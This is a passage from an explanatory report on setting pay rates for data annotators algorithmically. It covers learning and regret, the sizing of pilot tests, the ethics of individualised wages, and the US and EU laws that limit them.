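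How much a wrong formula costs depends on the true curve. In the running example, the true curve isn't logistic, because accuracy never exceeds 90%. If the company fits a logistic curve to the correct accuracies at $0 and $1, it will set pay at $0.45 instead of $0.37 and lose only about one cent a label.

A jump in accuracy is much worse. Suppose an annotator is right 60% of the time below $0.60 and 90% of the time from $0.60 up. If the company fits a logistic curve to the accuracies at $0 and $1, it will pay about $0.50, where accuracy is still 60%. That leaves it 90 cents a label worse off than paying $0.60, and worse off than paying nothing. The company can't detect the problem from labels at $0 and $1, because a curve with two free parameters can fit any two accuracies. About 30 checked labels at $0.50 would probably be enough to detect it, since the curve predicts an accuracy of 79%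 there.

Pricing simulations have shown similar problems. *Close the Gaps* (2011) tested pricing policies built for linear or exponential demand. When demand was neither, their regret typically did not shrink to zero as the market grew. An algorithm that used no demand formula kept improving, and in large markets it beat a policy that used the correct formula. In *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2025), regret rose as the seller's linear model departed further from the true one.

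### A short pilot and then one rate

The simplest alternative to continuous tuning is to test a few rates, choose the best and keep it. Companies often choose a test length that should give a statistically significant result. *Test & Roll* (2018), a paper on marketing experiments, argues that this makes tests too long, because too many people get the worse treatment while the test runs. The sample needed for significance can even be larger than the whole population. When the population is limited, a test can be worth running even if it is too small to reach significance.

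The same holds for pay. Suppose a company knows that two rates differ in cost by 0.02 but not which is cheaper. It tests both, pays $2 to check each test label, and then uses whichever rate did better. The table shows the price of the checks plus the expected loss from using the worse rate during and after the test.

| Checked labels at each rate | Chance of choosing the worse rate | Total loss, 100,000 labels | Total loss, 1 million labels |
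|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (toss a coin) | 50% | $3,300 | $33,300 |
| 100 | 36% | $2,800 | $24,500 |
| 400 | 24% | $3,200 | $17,600 |
| 1,600 | 8% | $7,000 | $11,700 |
| 3,200 | 2% | $13,200 | $14,500 |

For a project of 100,000 labels, the best test uses about 120 labels at each rate. It picks the worse rate about a third of the time, but it costs much less than a test with the 3,200 labels needed for a difference of two standard errors. That larger test would cost four times as much as choosing a rate by coin toss. For a project of a million labels, the best test uses about 1,700 at each rate.

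These figures assume that each checked label comes from a different person. If only two people worked at each rate, and annotators' accuracies had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the choice of people alone would add an error of about 10 points to the comparison. A pilot should therefore take a few labels from each of many annotators. Its results would show the crowd's average response, so they couldn't be used to determine what any one person should earn.

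In the worst case, a single pilot's total loss grows as T^(3/4), which over 200,000 labels gives an average loss of 0.047, compared with 0.017 for continuous tuning, ignoring constants. A few more pay revisions can close this gap, because the number of batches needed for the best growth rate increases only as log log T. *Lipschitz Bandits with Batched Feedback* (Feng, Huang and Wang, 2021) proves that no algorithm can achieve that rate with fewer batches, apart from a constant factor. A company could therefore start with a small pilot and revise pay a handful of times as labels accumulate.

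## Limits on paying individuals different rates

Setting a separate rate for each annotator can save money without improving any labels, because part of the saving comes from paying less to people who will accept less. That saving lowers regret, which doesn't include what the annotator loses. Critics want to restrict the practice, and some laws already limit it. In the running example, a minimum wage would cost the company about half a cent per label. A ban on individual rates would mostly rule out something the company couldn't do well anyway, because it has too few labels.

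### What regret leaves out

Suppose two annotators are each right 80% of the time. One will work for $0.20 a label, while the other refuses anything below $0.50. An algorithm that learns a rate for each of them will end up paying close to those two amounts. After 10,000 labels each, the first has earned about $2,000 and the second about $5,000 for equally good work.

If the company paid both annotators $0.50, its regret against separate rates would rise by 0.09 for each of the first annotator's labels, but the labels would be no worse. The $3,000 the company lost would go to that annotator, whereas nobody gains from a wrong label.

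Annotators who work well at any pay rate are also paid poorly. If an annotator is right 90% of the time regardless of pay, the cost is lowest at the smallest amount they will accept. The annotator in the running example gets $0.37 for being right 80% of the time, because the algorithm sets pay according to how much an annotator's work improves with more money, not how accurate it is.

A company that cares about its annotators' earnings can include them in the cost. Let θ (theta) be the value it puts on a dollar in an annotator's hands, compared with a dollar of its own. The cost of a label becomes

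1 − p(c) + λ(1 − θ)c

and any of the earlier algorithms can minimise this instead. With θ = 0.5, the best pay in the running example rises from $0.37 to $0.60. The company loses about 6 cents a label by its original measure, and the annotator earns 23 cents more, though some of that pays for extra effort.

Exploration also affects annotators unequally. In the earlier example of UCB1 with five pay levels and 10,000 labels, annotators as a group earn about $4,400, compared with $3,700 at the best rate, because the algorithm tests high rates as well as low ones. But annotators who are assigned the low rates, which include $0, don't benefit from the higher total.

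### The case against individual wages

In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, Dubal (2023) draws on legal analysis and interviews with gig workers. She objects that companies can use data about each worker, and formulas the worker never sees, to pay as little as that person is likely to accept. Drivers can't predict what they will earn in an hour, so logging in becomes a kind of gamble. She argues that this undermines economic stability for low-income workers, many of them from racial minorities.

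Kala (2025) compares paying individuals different rates to first-degree price discrimination, in which a seller charges each customer the most they would pay. People with few other options tend to have low reservation wages (the lowest pay they would accept), so an algorithm that finds those wages pays the least to the people who most need the money. The algorithm needs only a record of which offers each person accepted.

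Evidence from individual cases is harder to interpret. WFDD (2023) describes two brothers who opened their Uber apps in the same room. The app showed them nearly identical jobs but offered one of them slightly more pay, and they could only guess why. An algorithm testing rates at random could produce the same result without having learned anything about either brother.

Rewarding skill can justify a bonus for measured quality, offered to everyone on the same terms, but not tuning each annotator's rate individually. Even the bonus can be unfair if it pays for matching a reference label that reflects majority taste. Suppose the company pays $0.60 for each match. A careful annotator with typical tastes who matches 80% of the time earns an average of $0.48 a label, while an equally careful one with unusual tastes who matches 60% of the time earns $0.36.

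A better argument for individual rates is that they can give work to people who would otherwise get none. Suppose nine out of ten annotators accept $0.20 and the tenth wants $0.50. Paying everyone $0.50 would add $3.20 in wages for every ten offers, but the tenth annotator's label is worth $2.67 to the company. Under a single rate, the company would therefore offer $0.20, and the tenth annotator would get no work.

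Kim and Eisler (2026) point out in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that an algorithm's biases are easier to measure than a manager's because its outputs are reproducible. A company could replay its records through the pay-setting rule to check whether some groups ended up with lower rates, but this helps only if it keeps the records and someone runs the check.

Companies can also limit how pay varies between individuals. They could set a minimum rate for everyone, or vary pay only between broad groups, such as people with different qualifications. They could also keep base pay the same and vary only bonuses. Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions* asks whether a ban should still allow bonuses that a company offers consistently to all its workers.

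### Experimenting on people's pay

A pay trial pays some people less than others for the same work, usually without telling them. University researchers normally need an ethics board's approval to run one, but a company changing its own rates usually doesn't.

The company can pay the lower-paid group the difference afterwards. Suppose it compares $0.37 with $0.60 and buys 1,700 labels at each rate. Raising the lower group to $0.60 at the end costs $391, while checking all 3,400 labels at $2 each costs $6,800. But the company can't promise the top-up in advance, because then both groups would be working for $0.60 and the trial couldn't compare the two rates. Annotators would therefore have to agree to take part without knowing every detail.

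A fair compromise would be to tell annotators that rates vary within a stated range, let them leave without penalty, and explain the trial when it ends. The lowest rate should be one the company is willing to defend as permanent pay. Assigning trial rates only to new recruits would avoid cutting anyone's existing pay.

### Minimum wages and equal pay

Minimum-wage laws generally protect employees but not independent contractors, so an annotator's legal status often determines whether their pay has a legal minimum. Equitable Growth notes that gig workers reclassified as employees could demand a minimum wage and overtime, but that companies could still personalise pay above that minimum.

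California's minimum wage has been $16.90 an hour since January 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *New California Laws for 2026 and Beyond* (2025). An annotator who spends a minute and a half on each pair would need about 42 cents a label to earn that much, more than the best rate in the running example.

The US Equal Pay Act of 1963 requires employers to pay men and women equally for equal work, with exceptions for seniority, merit, the quantity or quality of production, and any factor other than sex. An employer can therefore pay two men different rates under the Act. If women on average accepted lower offers, an algorithm could still create a pay gap between men and women without using data on anyone's sex. US courts have disagreed about whether previous salary counts as a factor other than sex, and much the same question arises when a worker is paid less because of a low reservation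 wage.

Fordham Law News reports Dubal's view that algorithmic wage discrimination is legal in the US as long as it doesn't violate minimum-wage or antidiscrimination laws.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) sets rules for people who find work through digital platforms. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including regulation of employment status* explains that if the facts show that a platform controls and directs someone's work, the law presumes an employment relationship unless the platform proves otherwise. An annotator who became an employee this way could become entitled to a minimum wage.

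The directive also entitles workers to information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions and a way to contest those decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Platforms may not use automated systems in a way that puts undue pressure on workers, according to the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA, 2024).

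Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The day before the deadline, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). In most of the EU, annotators therefore can't yet rely on national rules that implement the directive.

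The directive covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, so it should apply to annotators in the EU who work through a platform that sets their pay automatically. It is less clear whether the directive applies to an AI company that recruits annotators directly for its own work.

### State rules in the US

California's rules are the most likely to affect annotators. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) cover automated decisions about the compensation of employees and independent contractors. They require a risk assessment before a company uses a system to make such decisions, and their examples of possible harm include paying people less on the basis of profiling.

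The law firm Akin says companies already using these systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions. They will have to notify people before using the system and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The rules protect only California residents and generally apply to businesses with revenue above $26.6 million or large volumes of personal data, according to Littler's *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations*.

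A company can avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a person make the decision. That person must understand the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. EPIC's *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking on Risk Assessment, Cybersecurity* objected to the proposed version of this test because employers would judge for themselves whether they met it, and workers wouldn't know there was anything to challenge.

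Colorado's governor vetoed a stricter bill on 2 June 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026) would have banned individualised wages based on data from observing workers or drawing inferences about them. It made an exception for pay based solely on seniority or a worker's tasks, if the company disclosed what data it used and how. The exception would probably have covered a higher rate for harder pairs, but probably not a rate based on someone's past refusals. Critics quoted by HR Dive said the definitions were broad enough to cover ordinary scheduling and HR software.

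Other measures do less for annotators' pay:

- California's SB 947, whose text GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, takes effect in July 2027. It requires human corroboration when an employer relies mainly on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee, but it doesn't restrict ordinary pay-setting.
- The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) is a bill to prohibit "surveillance wages", introduced in February.

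Lawmakers have moved faster on consumer prices than on pay. Seattle banned personalised pricing in October 2026 and New York City's council approved a ban in November, as Smalley (2026) reported in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*.

### What the limits do to the algorithm

The table applies several possible limits to the two annotators who would work for $0.20 and $0.50. Both are right 80% of the time in every row, so only their wages change.

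| Limit | Pay to the first | Pay to the second | Wages for two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.20 | $0.50 | $0.70 |
| Right to opt out and receive a standard $0.35 | $0.35 | $0.50 | $0.85 |
| Floor of $0.42 | $0.42 | $0.50 | $0.92 |
| One shared rate | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

A pay floor removes every arm below it, so the company spreads its grid over a shorter range and learning gets slightly easier. With a floor of $0.42, the regret bound for a fixed grid falls by about a sixth.

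The floor also costs the company little in the running example. It raises pay by 5.6 cents a label, but the resulting 1.6 percentage point rise in accuracy is worth 5.2 cents. If the annotator takes two minutes per pair instead of a minute and a half, the floor is 56 cents and the company loses about 5 cents a label. An hourly minimum therefore gives the company a reason to drop slow annotators, even if they are careful.

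If the company applies equal pay for equal work to individuals, it has to pay every annotator the same rate. It then has to pool everyone's labels, which it should usually do anyway because few annotators supply enough labels to fit separate curves. But the rule makes experiments harder because the company can no longer pay two groups different rates at the same time. It has to change everyone's pay together and separate the effect of the change from the effects of practice and fatigue.

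If annotators know that the standard rate is $0.35, a right to opt out of individual rates effectively sets a minimum for each person's pay. Anyone whom the algorithm would pay less has a reason to opt out, so the company still pays some people more than the standard rate but loses the savings from paying others less. The annotators who remain are also no longer a random sample, and their response curve may differ from that of the whole group.

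**Notice and human review** limit how often the company can change rates. A manager could review a handful of changes a year, but nobody can meaningfully review a new rate after every label. The batched algorithms described earlier keep nearly the same regret rate with only a few revisions, so this limit does little harm when the response curve is stable, but the company will take longer to detect a change in the curve.

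Disclosure can also make it easier for annotators to earn a raise by working badly. The risk is smaller with a shared rate, because one annotator among a hundred has little effect on it.

### Regret against the best permitted policy

Once a limit applies, the company needs a benchmark that respects it. Let m be the lowest cost at any pay rate, as before, and let m_P be the lowest cost at a permitted one. The total loss compared with the unrestricted best is then

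T(m_P − m) + R_P(T)

where R_P(T) is regret against the best permitted rate. The first term is the price of the limit, which no algorithm can reduce. The second is the cost of learning. For separate rates, the same split works with the best permitted set of rates for all the annotators.

R_P is the right measure for comparing algorithms that must obey the same law. Under ordinary regret, an algorithm that illegally paid $0.37 could look better than one that paid the legal minimum. Someone deciding whether to adopt a limit also needs to know the first term and what annotators would gain from the limit. A company that restricts itself for convenience should also report the first term, because it chose a weaker benchmark.

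A limit on pay can remove the need to learn the best rate. With a floor of $0.42 and diminishing returns to pay, the best permitted rate in the running example is the floor. A company that knew its best rate without the floor was below $0.42 could pay the minimum from the first label and have no regret relative to the best permitted rate.
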